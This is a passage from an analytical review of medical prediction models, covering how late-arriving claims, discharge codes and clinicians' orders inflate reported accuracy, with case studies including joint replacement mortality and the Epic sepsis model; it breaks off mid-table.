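The researchers predicted death between one and twelve months after surgery for 98,090 Medicare patients who had a hip or knee replacement in 2010. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. Their model was a form of logistic regression that discards inputs of little value. It used 3,305 inputs about the patients' age, sex, location, illnesses and use of health care. The researchers trained it on two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest.

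Overall, 4.2% of the patients died in that period. For the 1% the model ranked as riskiest, Kleinberg and colleagues give a death rate of 56% in the text but 43.5% in the table of results. The lower figure fits better with their statement that this group accounted for 10% of all the futile operations. In the test group, 1% is about 327 patients, so a rate of 43.5% means about 142 deaths, roughly a tenth of the 1,370 or so expected in the whole test group at the overall rate.

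They then simulated replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with lower-risk patients who also qualified for the operation. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people more likely to benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, almost four for every futile operation avoided.

The inputs came from claims dated before the operation, and the researchers did not allow for the delay before claims reach the insurer. They note that some of the operations may have followed a fracture or another emergency. A patient who breaks a hip on Monday and receives a new joint on Tuesday may have an ambulance bill dated Monday. The surgeon knows about the fall, but the insurer will not receive the bill for weeks. Older people who break a hip are often frail, so bills like this could explain part of the model's success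 with the riskiest patients.

Planned operations raise a different problem because the surgeon and patient usually agree on the operation weeks or months ahead, and the patient then has tests and other appointments to prepare. A model meant to inform that decision should use data only up to the day they make it. A model that uses all claims up to the day of surgery has information from after the decision, as well as bills that had not yet arrived.

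A clinic can also use information that claims don't contain. *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty* reports a model that predicts death within a year of a hip or knee replacement with an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.648 for a count of the patient's other diseases. Age was the most important input, but poor kidney function, anaemia and low albumin also raised the predicted risk. A claim usually records a blood test but not its result, which the surgeon can often have on the same day. The laboratory values don't account for all of the 0.113 improvement, since the fuller model also included age and recent use of health care.

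### Six-month mortality and the direction of an illness

Makar, Ghassemi and colleagues (2015) wanted to help patients and doctors discuss care near the end of life. In *Short-term Mortality Prediction for Elderly Patients Using Medicare Claims Data*, they set the prediction date at 1 July 2010 and used the previous year's claims to predict death in the following six months. They drew four groups of 20,000 people aged over 65, who had cancer or another tumour, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, heart failure or dementia. They developed their models on half of each group and tested them on the other half.

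Earlier claims-based models mostly recorded whether a patient had each disease. Makar and colleagues instead counted the medical visits connected with each disease, separately for the most recent three months and the nine months before. Two patients with heart failure might each have had ten visits in the year, but one who had eight of them in the last three months is probably getting worse. They also added signs of how well patients could manage on their own, such as claims for a walking frame or codes for muscle weakness.

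In the tumour group, these new inputs raised the best AUROC from 0.780 to 0.826. The same method gave 0.811 for lung disease, 0.752 for heart failure and 0.715 for dementia. The AUROC was higher in groups where the people who later died and those who survived differed more in their average number of recorded diagnoses.

Makar and colleagues are right that insurers and care providers already have the types of data used as inputs, but the researchers used service dates and assumed no delay. Missing claims would be especially harmful to a model that looks for a rise in visits. For example, a patient might see a doctor twice a month for nine months, then four times a month for three months as the illness gets worse. The last month's count of four is well above the average of 2.4 for the previous eleven months. But given how quickly doctors' claims reach Medicare, on average only 1.8 of the last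 month's four visits would be on file, compared with 2.3 a month for the earlier period, so the patient would seem to be improving.

A model trained on complete records would probably lower its estimate of this patient's risk. The developers could prevent this by training it on records that are incomplete in the same way, so that it learned what a low count in the latest month usually means.

Makar and colleagues tried eleven other ways of dividing up the year. Separating the last month from the rest worked best in three of the four groups, but it raised the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.004. Every version included the last month, so the comparison does not measure how much accuracy a model would lose without it.

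The choice of patients also relied on information that arrives late. Makar and colleagues excluded people who were enrolled in hospice on 1 July, which is sensible because their doctors already expected them to die soon. An insurer with only claims data would not yet know about many of the most recent enrolments, so its model would give some of its highest risk estimates to hospice patients, who no longer needed to be identified.

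### Deaths in hindsight and deaths in advance

About a quarter of Medicare's spending goes to people in their last year of life. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2018) argue in *Predictive modeling of U.S. health care spending in late life* that treating this as evidence of waste, as commentators often do, depends on hindsight. Hospitals spend more on people who are very ill, but some of those people recover, and no one can tell at the time which spending is going to people who will die.

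Einav and colleagues studied 5.6 million people who were alive on 1 January 2008, 5% of whom died that year. Spending at the end of life is usually measured by counting back twelve months from each person's date of death. By this method, the people who died accounted for 21% of spending. But the twelve months can only be chosen once the date of death is known, and for someone who died on 10 January, nearly all of them fall in 2007. When the researchers instead counted everyone's spending forward from 1 January, the share fell to 15%.

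Even this figure assumes that we know who will die. The study's model combined three machine-learning methods to predict death within a year from each person's age, sex, location, diagnoses and use of health care. Its AUROC was 0.867. Yet fewer than one in ten of the people who died had a predicted risk above 50%, and everyone above that level together accounted for less than 5% of spending. The 1% of people with the highest predicted risk had risks of 46% or more, and 45% of them were still alive a year later.

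A model can have a high AUROC despite this uncertainty because AUROC measures only how well the model ranks people. To show how better predictions might change the result, Einav and colleagues moved each person's predicted risk a tenth of the way towards the actual outcome, which was 100% for those who died and 0% for those who survived. Someone with a predicted risk of 5% would go up to 14.5% if they later died and down to 4.5% if they survived. This raised the AUROC to 0.963, higher than they had found in any published model. But the lowest predicted risk among the riskiest 1% of people was still only about 47%, and this group still accounted for about 5% of spending.

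This artificial model is a useful example because the size of the leak is known. A leak that changes each estimate by at most ten percentage points can make the ranking look almost perfect while leaving nearly everyone's future uncertain. Someone who looked only at the model's AUROC would therefore overestimate how well it predicts death.

Decisions about expensive treatment often come when a patient enters hospital. Einav and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for 1.2 million people at admission, adding the admitting diagnosis, which is known by then. About 21% of these patients died within a year, and the model's AUROC was 0.844. Fewer than 4% of those who died had a predicted risk above 80%. Even among patients with metastatic cancer, 63% of whom died within the year, only 12% of those who died had a predicted risk that high.

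These models also used service dates without allowing for delay. Some inputs described care in the last day, three days or week before the prediction. Others came from Medicare's summary of each person's chronic conditions at the end of 2007, which could not have been complete on 1 January 2008 because many of the December bills had yet to arrive. The summary was also important to the model. Removing the chronic conditions reduced the share of variation in the predicted risks that the inputs could account for from 81.5% to 73.7%, a larger drop than for any other group of inputs.

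Leaving out the delay in claims strengthens the main conclusion of Einav and colleagues. Their model had more information than anyone could have had at the time, and it still identified few people who were almost certain to die. With only the claims that had arrived, it would presumably have identified fewer. The same omission weakens the case made by Kleinberg and colleagues, because their proposal to redirect operations depends on the model doing as well in use as it did in testing.

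### What a clinic gains from claims

Morawski and colleagues did allow for the delay in claims when they predicted whether adult patients at Atrius Health would be admitted to hospital within six months, excluding admissions for childbirth. Their data covered 185,388 patients on four prediction dates in 2014 and 2015, and about 5% had such an admission. They used the practices' own electronic records from the twelve months up to the day before the prediction, but took claims from a twelve-month period that ended three months earlier. This excluded claims information that the practices would not normally have received by the prediction date.

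The model using only the practices' records and the model using only claims both had an AUROC of 0.840, even though the claims were missing three months of data. Using both sources gave 0.846, which was not a statistically significant improvement over either alone. A practice with good records could therefore have done without the claims, at least for this outcome.

The claims model's strongest inputs help explain why it did so well without recent data. They included sickle cell anaemia, rare inherited disorders of fat and sugar storage, a heart transplant and an age of 76 or over. A patient who had a heart transplant four years ago will usually have many older claims that show it, so losing the last three months makes little difference. Lag should matter more when the outcome depends on a recent change, such as a new cancer or a fall. The models that used only medications did worst, with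 an AUROC of 0.602 for the weakest, even though Medicare gets most drug records within a month.

The three-month gap is a simplification, because some claims arrive earlier and a few are still missing after three months. But the developers trained and tested the model on data about as old as the data it would have in use, so the score of 0.840 is a fairer estimate of its performance than one based on service dates would be. They also found that the combined model overestimated the chance of admission for patients with predicted risks above 30%, the patients a practice would be most likely to contact.

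Deardorff and colleagues tested the value of outside data over a longer period. They followed 62,014 veterans aged 75 or over from visits to Veterans Affairs clinics in 2014 until April 2020, by which time 49% had died. Many veterans also receive care elsewhere that Medicare pays for, and the clinics' records may not show it. They built four models with 100 inputs each. One used only the clinics' records, and the others added Medicare claims, information on whether patients could do everyday tasks such as dressing and shopping, or both.

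| Information in the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Clinic records | 0.804 |
| Clinic records and everyday tasks | 0.809 |
| Clinic records and Medicare claims | 0.811 |
| All three | 0.814 |

The claims included illnesses that the clinics had missed. Adding Medicare claims to the clinic records raised the share of veterans with a heart failure diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.2%. But the extra diagnoses improved few predictions. Deardorff and colleagues counted how many people moved across a predicted risk of 50% when both kinds of outside data were added to the model. Among the 24,286 people in the development group who died, 1,106 correctly moved above 50% and 1,038 wrongly moved below it, a net gain of 68. Among the 25,326 survivors, the net gain was 333.

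A likely reason is that the clinic records already contained indirect signs of the same problems. A veteran who gets cancer treatment elsewhere may mention it at a yearly check-up, and someone who can no longer manage at home may have seen a social worker. Also, 93% of the patients needed no help with basic tasks such as washing and eating, so asking about those tasks gave the model little information.

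The small gain of 0.007 from Medicare claims may overstate what they would add in practice, because Deardorff and colleagues treated claims from the year before each visit as already available, when such data usually reach researchers one to two years late. But only about 40% of the veterans had any Medicare data, so the average may hide a larger benefit for those who had a lot of care elsewhere. Claims might also help more in predicting death within a few months than over six years. Deardorff and colleagues conclude that the improvement probably does not justify the work of linking the data, which seems right for guiding decisions such as whether to continue cancer screening.

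Neither of these comparisons isolates how much accuracy is lost to the delay. To measure that, a researcher would have to score a model on the same patients twice, first with all claims for care before the decision and then with only those that had arrived by then. The processing dates in Medicare's database make this possible. Li and colleagues have already used incomplete claims data for an easier task, estimating the country's monthly hospital readmission rates. They built separate forecasting models for months at different stages of completeness and compared the estimates with the finished data a year later. Their approach works because claims arrive at a similar pace from year to year, so the final total can be estimated from the early ones. A prognostic model's task is harder because its predictions depend on which patients the missing claims belong to.

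## Studies of stored records: how much late information raises scores, and how often it is used

Few researchers seem to have scored a model on the same hospital patients with and without the late information. More often, researchers build a model with late inputs and show that its score is implausibly high, or they count the published models that use such inputs.

### Predicting death from the codes of a finished stay

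Ramadan and colleagues used only the ICD codes from a hospital stay to predict whether the patient would die during it, leaving out age, blood pressure and laboratory results. They deliberately built models that no hospital could use, since the codes were finalized after discharge. The data covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from the MIMIC database in Boston.

About 2% of the admissions ended in death. The researchers split the admissions by date, kept a fifth for testing and removed test patients who also appeared in the training data. Three common types of model had AUROCs of 0.971, 0.973 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used the same database and many more kinds of input.

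The most influential codes explain why. In one model, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the predicted odds of death by 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for palliative care by 98. If a patient's other codes implied a 1% risk of death, adding the palliative care code would raise it to about 50%. In each of the other two models, palliative care, acute respiratory failure and a do-not-resuscitate order were among the four most important inputs.

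Some influential codes had no obvious link to death. In one model, the code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important input. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff are more likely to document such a minor problem when the patient is fairly stable, so the code may be a sign of survival. A finished list of codes therefore contains information about how the stay went, even in entries that seem unrelated to the outcome.

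Some of the accuracy came from information that a fair model could also have used. The leading codes also included a ruptured abdominal aneurysm and bleeding in the brain, which doctors often discover within hours of arrival. Chronic conditions such as diabetes may be on file from earlier visits.

The researchers showed that the AUROC of 0.97 for the Boston patients was implausible, but not how much of it was inflation. To measure that, they would have needed a second model for the same patients that used only codes from earlier admissions, and they did not build one. Models with codes from the previous year's bills had an AUROC of 0.82 for death in hospital on the 9.2 million Medicare admissions. The gap suggests a large effect, but the patients were different. The Boston patients were 59 years old on average, and a model can rank patients more easily when the group includes many younger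 people who are unlikely to die.

### Blood pressure drugs and a missing comparison

*Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2018) describes a model whose predictors included blood pressure drugs. It used records from hospitals and clinics across Maine to estimate who would receive a first diagnosis of high blood pressure in the following year. The researchers trained the model on 823,627 people with records from 2013 and tested it on 680,810 people with records from 2014, obtaining an AUROC of 0.870 in the test. Of the 41,329 people in the highest risk category, 51% received the diagnosis within a year. The researchers reported that the model was already in use in Maine.

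The model had 169 inputs, 98 of which were prescriptions. Critics pointed out in 2021 that five of the six most important inputs were common blood pressure drugs, such as lisinopril and amlodipine. The prescriptions satisfy the timing rule, but many people taking these drugs probably already had high blood pressure.

The study's design made this problem more likely. Ye and colleagues excluded anyone with an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure, but their records began in January 2013, so they could look back only one year for the training group. They counted 11.2% of this group as developing high blood pressure in 2014, a very high rate for a new disease, especially as nearly half the group was under 35. Some of the people counted had probably had the condition for years without a code for it in 2013. The rate was 8.8% in the test group, which was younger and had two years of records.

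The critics asked for the AUROC without the drugs. The journal invited a reply, but the corresponding author did not respond, so it is unknown how much the drugs inflated the AUROC.

The critics ran their own comparison on a different problem, predicting admission to intensive care from Mexican records of patients with COVID-19. The model had an AUROC of 0.76 when its inputs included mechanical ventilation and 0.64 when they did not, so removing ventilation cut its advantage over guessing by almost half. Its positive predictive value fell from 49% to 17%. Ventilation is clearly a late input, because doctors usually start it after a patient has reached intensive care.

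### An autism label calculated from the inputs

Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, measured an even larger drop, but the inputs they removed were not late information. They combined the records of 7,129 people from two public datasets that researchers often use to build autism screening models. Each record contains the answers to ten screening questions, the total score and a label for autistic traits. Earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95% for predicting this label.

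For the 1,054 toddlers, the label was "yes" whenever the total score was above 3 and "no" otherwise. Among the 6,075 older children and adults, everyone labelled "yes" had scored at least 6, but so had 1,076 people labelled "no".

The best models had an AUROC of 1.000 with all the inputs, 0.946 with the ten answers but not the total, and 0.766 with only age, sex, jaundice at birth and family history. A clinic would have the questionnaire answers when it ran the model, so no inputs would be missing in real use. But the model has learned to add up a questionnaire, which a person can do without it. Removing the answers from the inputs still leaves a label based on the questionnaire. To test whether a model can predict autism, researchers would need diagnoses that clinicians had made independently of the questionnaire.

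Even the score of 0.766 partly reflects how the researchers assembled the data. About 69% of the toddlers had a positive label, compared with 30% of the older group. Ben Ammar and Karamti point out that a model can use age to identify which dataset a person came from. Predicting from the dataset alone would give an AUROC of about 0.61.

### Notes that mention going home

Doctors' notes can reveal a decision before anyone carries it out. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) studied 1,956 hospital stays for planned spine surgery, 438 of which ended the next day, and trained a language model to predict next-day discharge from the notes. Words such as "discharge", "dc" and "tomorrow" were among the strongest influences on the predictions, even though staff had written all the notes before the patient left.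 A surgeon may already have written that the patient would probably go home in the morning.

The researchers masked the most influential discharge words in the training notes and retrained the model. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85, and the share of next-day discharges it identified fell from 68% to 57%. But its predicted probabilities improved. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, fell from 0.093 to 0.071.

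The researchers left the discharge words in the test notes, so this comparison does not show how the model would do with notes that lack them. They also did not try masking random words, as they acknowledge, so some of the change may come from masking in general.

Whether these words count as leakage depends on the user, as with antibiotic orders. Someone planning tomorrow's beds should consider the surgeon's plan, but a surgeon who wants an independent view of whether the patient is ready to leave would mostly get their own opinion back.

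The way the researchers selected notes may matter more than the words in them. For patients who left the day after surgery, they kept only notes from the day of the operation. For everyone else, they removed notes written from the day before discharge onwards. If this description is exact, a patient who left on the fifth day after surgery could have notes from the third day, but a patient who left the day after surgery could not. The model could then learn from how the researchers had cut the records, as the sepsis model at Duke did. Elsewhere, the researchers describe all the notes as coming from the day of surgery. If that is correct, this problem would not arise.

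Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme result in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*. Their models combined notes with other data on spine surgery patients, and after masking, three of the four predicted no next-day discharges. But masking may not be why the models failed, because the tests with and without masking can't have used the same patients and outcomes. A model that predicts everyone will stay is correct only for the patients who do, so the reported accuracy of 96% means that 96% of patients stayed. In the test without masking, only 78% stayed.

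### What the paired tests have in common

The table puts these results beside the earlier one on heart attacks from Bin Tareaf and colleagues.

| What the model predicts | Inputs removed | AUROC before | AUROC after | Would the inputs be missing at decision time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care for COVID-19 | Mechanical ventilation | 0.76 | 0.64 | Usually |
| Past heart attack | Two inputs that tend to follow a diagnosis | 0.89 | 0.84 | Often, in undiagnosed people |
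| Autism screening label | Questionnaire answers and total | 1.000 | 0.766 | No |
| Discharge the next day | Discharge words in the training notes | 0.88 | 0.85 | No |

The drops range from 0.03 to 0.23, but their average would mean little because the researchers removed such different things. Only the ventilation test directly measures the value of an input that arrives too late. It covers one input in one dataset, and any other late inputs would have stayed in both versions.

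In all four cases, the researchers removed the inputs and then trained a new model. None of them measured how much performance would drop if a hospital ran the original model with those inputs blank. That drop could be much larger.

### How much doctors' orders reveal

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an order for a white blood cell count can help predict survival. Patients with an abnormal count were more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual time, such as the middle of the night.

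To test how well a model could predict from such clues, the researchers used itemized charges from 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018, for the 42.9 million stays mentioned earlier. The charges for a patient with a heart attack might include a heart tracing, two tests for the protein troponin, aspirin and the blood thinner heparin. The data did not include test results, blood pressure or notes. The model used each patient's charges from the first calendar day, along with basic details such as age, insurance and type of admission.

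Its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for an earlier model that used full medical records. For readmission within 30 days the scores were 0.71 and 0.77, and for a stay of a week or more they were 0.82 and 0.86.

The full-record scores came from different patients at two hospitals, so this is not a paired test. The full-record model was also tuned to each hospital and had a full 24 hours of data. The charges-only model used data only up to midnight, so it had half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 23:30. These differences probably lowered its scores, and a fairer comparison might show a smaller gap.

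Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model must score higher than this before it can guide decisions about individual patients. The warning is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't show that models with full records rely on orders. A patient in shock has both low blood pressure and a long list of urgent orders, and a model could rank patients in much the same way from either. To find out whether a model relies on the orders, a researcher would have to remove them from the full records and retrain the model on the same patients.

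The proposed minimum score is also questionable. A model that used only routine measurements might have an AUROC below 0.89 and still be valuable if it identified patients before anyone had ordered anything. A model could also beat 0.89 by combining orders with other late signs of the staff's concern, without giving warnings any earlier.

The researchers give a convincing example of how such a model could mislead. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The result reassures the doctor, but the model still predicts a high risk because it learned that patients who have this test often do badly. If the doctor trusts the model, they may order more tests to find out what is wrong, and those orders could raise the predicted risk further.

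The meaning of an order also depends on the patient's diagnosis. A model the researchers trained only on heart attack patients predicted outcomes for them better than the model trained on everyone. The researchers suggest that once doctors have diagnosed a condition that has a standard treatment, any departure from that treatment becomes informative. The improvement in prediction depends on doctors having already diagnosed the patient.

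### Comparing other kinds of leakage

Late inputs are one of several faults that can inflate a score. Roth (*Which Leakage Types Matter?*, 2026) ran 29 experiments on a collection of 2,047 public datasets from many fields. Most of the experiments compared a correct test with one that had a single deliberate fault. The table gives the main results.

| Fault | Average rise in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the inputs, or similar preparation, before separating the training and test cases | 0.005 or less |
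| Using the test results to choose among several models | 0.040 |
| Training a model with ten different random starting points and reporting the best result | 0.045 |
| Including copies of test cases in the training data | More than 0.07 in extreme settings |
| Mixing earlier and later cases at random when the data change over time | 0.023 |

The effects depend on the amount of data. Half of the datasets had fewer than about 1,900 cases, which makes it easy for one version of a model to do well by luck. The gain from choosing the best random starting point disappeared once datasets reached 5,000 cases. Preparing the data before splitting them made almost no difference, although textbooks often warn against it.

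None of the experiments that Roth lists added an input that would be missing when the model made its prediction. If a dataset already contained such an input, it would be present in both the correct test and the faulty one, and the comparison would cancel out its effect. Roth's ranking therefore can't show whether late inputs matter more or less than the other faults. The difference of 0.12 in the ventilation example exceeds all the averages in the table, but a single example chosen to illustrate a problem is likely to be more extreme than an average.

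### How often models use codes from the same stay

Ramadan and colleagues also checked how often published models use codes from the stay they make predictions about. In November 2024 they searched for papers that built prediction models with either of two versions of the MIMIC database. They ranked the papers by citations per year and worked down the list until they had 50 for each version.

Of these 100 papers, 92 predicted an outcome during the same admission. Of those 92, 37 (40%) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs, although the documentation for both versions of the database warns against this.

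The count measures how common the practice is, but not how much it affected each score, because the researchers did not rebuild the 37 models without the codes. Removing the codes might barely lower the score of a model that uses dozens of laboratory values and a single code for diabetes, but it could greatly lower the score of a model that uses every code from the stay, including cardiac arrest.

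The choice of much-cited papers may also have skewed the results, since such work may be more careful than average or may attract citations because its scores are unusually high. All of the papers used data from the same Boston hospital. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in private hospital databases, which often have poorer documentation, but acknowledge that they have no evidence for this.

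Kapoor and Narayanan collected examples of leakage from across the sciences. According to Roth, they first identified 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and by mid-2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list may have grown partly because more people were looking. It can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many papers in those fields are free of leakage. It also includes every kind of leakage, so it doesn't measure how often researchers use inputs that arrive too late.

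### What a high-risk rating means

Reviewers of medical prediction models often use a checklist called PROBAST. It covers how a study chose its participants, inputs and outcome, and how it analysed the data. Reviewers answer questions about each area and rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear.

*Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* covers 13 reports found by searching eight databases, and gives 12 of them a high-risk rating for their inputs. It identifies 12 reports of models meant for use at admission or catheter insertion, 10 of which used values that would not exist until later.

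Some of these values came from very late in the stay. One model's strongest input was a stay of more than 30 days in neurological intensive care, which multiplied the odds of infection by 272. The developers intended the model for use on admission to that unit. Two of another model's five inputs were whether the catheter had been in for at least 30 days and whether the patient had spent at least 14 days in intensive care.

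The reviewers treat the longer catheter times of infected patients as evidence that the extra days came after the infection. That may be true for some patients, but a catheter that stays in longer also gives bacteria more time to cause an infection.

The only report with a low-risk rating for its inputs used catheter time correctly, by making a new prediction each day and counting only the days so far. Its model's AUROC was 0.758 at a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Nine of the 13 reports gave AUROCs above 0.80 for the data used to develop their models, and one gave 0.993.

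Problems other than the late inputs may explain the difference between these studies. The model with an AUROC of 0.993 came from only 140 patients, 32 of whom had an infection. With so few cases, a model can fit chance patterns that won't appear in other patients. The studies also covered different groups of patients and defined infection in different ways.

A high-risk rating therefore means that a flaw in the study could have distorted its results. It does not measure the distortion or prove that a model without the late inputs would fail. But this review also explains which inputs were unavailable and why. That is enough to show that no one could use the 10 models that need those inputs as intended, however accurate they are.

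*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* used a newer version of the same checklist, and its ratings were very different. Of the 169 studies assessed, only one was rated high-risk for its inputs. The other 168 were rated unclear, because the papers gave too little information about when the inputs were available and how the researchers had prepared them.

Late inputs may be more common in kidney research than a comparison of 12 of 13 with 1 of 169 suggests, because they can be harder to detect there. The total number of days with a catheter is clearly unknown on the first day, but a creatinine value could come from before or after the prediction, and a reviewer can't tell which without a date. A study can therefore avoid a high-risk rating because of poor reporting.

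The kidney reviewers also found that 122 of the 169 studies identified disease that was already present, while 46 predicted a later outcome and one was ambiguous.

This count partly reflects the reuse of one convenient public dataset of 400 cases. Sixty of the studies used it or a copy of it, and all 60 identified existing disease. Without them, the share falls from 72% to 57% (62 of 109 studies). The reviewers also searched only one database, Scopus, and only for papers from 2021 onwards, so the share could be different in the wider literature.

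## Hospital systems in use: scores before and after clinicians act

A model running on a hospital's live computer system doesn't receive the late bills and codes that inflate scores in tests on stored records, but it still receives the orders of doctors who already suspect the problem. In sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, doctors often place those orders before the patient meets the formal definition.

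### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the medical record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model is a form of logistic regression. It adds up weighted inputs from the record, including antibiotics, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It produces a new score every 15 to 20 minutes throughout a patient's stay. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

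Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 for 38,455 stays at Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65, although the results varied widely between hospitals.

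In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. It had also dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will respond to sepsis, and it has few examples of cases they missed. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not consider its analysis wrong.

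Jercich reported Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model for the hospital. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but not changed the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Epic also pointed to 183 patients with sepsis whom the model had flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. An early warning could help these patients most, but the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find each one.

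### One set of scores and three cutoffs

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how the model's accuracy at Michigan depended on what clinicians had already done. The study used 77,582 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The researchers retrieved the scores that the live system had calculated during each stay.

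For each hospital stay, the researchers took the highest score before a cutoff, because the hospital would send an alert the first time a score reached the threshold. The first cutoff was discharge, the second was when the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and the third was the first sign of treatment. Signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen.

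| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row has little practical meaning because it includes scores calculated after the patient had sepsis. In the last row, 5% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so an alert at that stage gave staff almost no information about who was at risk.

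In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the four kinds of order before the patient met the criteria. Half of the antibiotic orders for these patients came at least 55 minutes before that point, and half of the blood culture orders came at least 46 minutes before it.

Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at 10:00, the model's score rises above the threshold at 10:20, and the patient meets the criteria at 10:46. The order was already in the database at 10:20, so the model used only information available at the time. A test with a cutoff at 10:46 would count the alert as a correct warning 26 minutes early, even though the doctor had already suspected an infection 20 minutes before the alert.

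A silent trial would not have prevented this problem, because the scores in all three rows came from a live system. Running a model live ensures that its inputs exist when it calculates the score, but researchers still have to choose a cutoff time that fits the decision. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes a model that predicts death in hospital. Its developers used only data available up to the order to admit the patient, when the admitting team could still act on the prediction.

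### Reasons for the fall to 0.47

The University of Michigan researchers think the model picks up clinicians' suspicions. This is plausible because antibiotics are among its inputs, but an earlier cutoff also leaves less information of every kind. A typical sepsis patient's record contained 22 orders for tests and drugs when clinicians placed their first relevant order, and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria.

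Kamran and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders in their records when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, although the difference was smaller for patients with more orders.

The researchers also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, basic details such as age, and earlier visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before treatment, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. More than half of the fall for Epic's model could therefore have happened even without orders. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of what Epic's model gained from orders. It could be too low, since nurses' assessments can also reflect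 concern about a patient, or too high, if short records reduce the accuracy of Epic's model more than that of the simple one.

Taking the highest score from each stay also tends to give longer stays a higher result, because they have more scores. Half of the patients without sepsis stayed at least 86 hours, long enough for about 258 scores at one every 20 minutes. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, after no more than about 15 scores. If a useless model gave every patient a new random score each time, the highest of 15 scores would exceed the highest of 258 only 15 times in 273, an AUROC of about 0.05. If all scores up to discharge were included, patients with sepsis would have about 804 scores, because they typically stayed 268 hours, and the same model would have an AUROC of about 0.76.

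Real scores change slowly over a stay, so the effect on Epic's model must have been much smaller, but it would still have raised the 0.87 and lowered the 0.62. It may also help explain why the last AUROC was slightly worse than guessing, if patients without sepsis kept most of their scores in that comparison.

The AUROC was 0.53 when only scores from before the blood culture order were counted, and 0.61 when the cutoff was the fluids order. Only 29% of the sepsis patients had an order for fluids, typically a few minutes after meeting the criteria, so the fluids cutoff removed few scores. The difference in AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model relied on cultures and not on fluids.

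Before clinicians acted, the scores did not separate the patients who would develop sepsis from the others. This is the finding that matters most to a hospital, and it holds whether or not the model was copying clinicians' suspicions. The evidence for copying is weaker, because a model that did not use clinicians' orders failed at the same point.

In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other studies had linked the model to 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and to antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. An alert that only repeats one doctor's suspicion could still speed up treatment if it prompts someone else to act. However, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that the 44% figure comes from a before-and-after study that identified patients by billing codes. If a hospital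 looks harder for sepsis and finds more mild cases, the death rate can fall without care improving. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which the model did not lead to earlier antibiotics.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Its developers trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. By August 2025, organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

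Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They repeated the test using only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

| Health system | Typical number of scores per patient | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians' first order |
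|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 93 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 83 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
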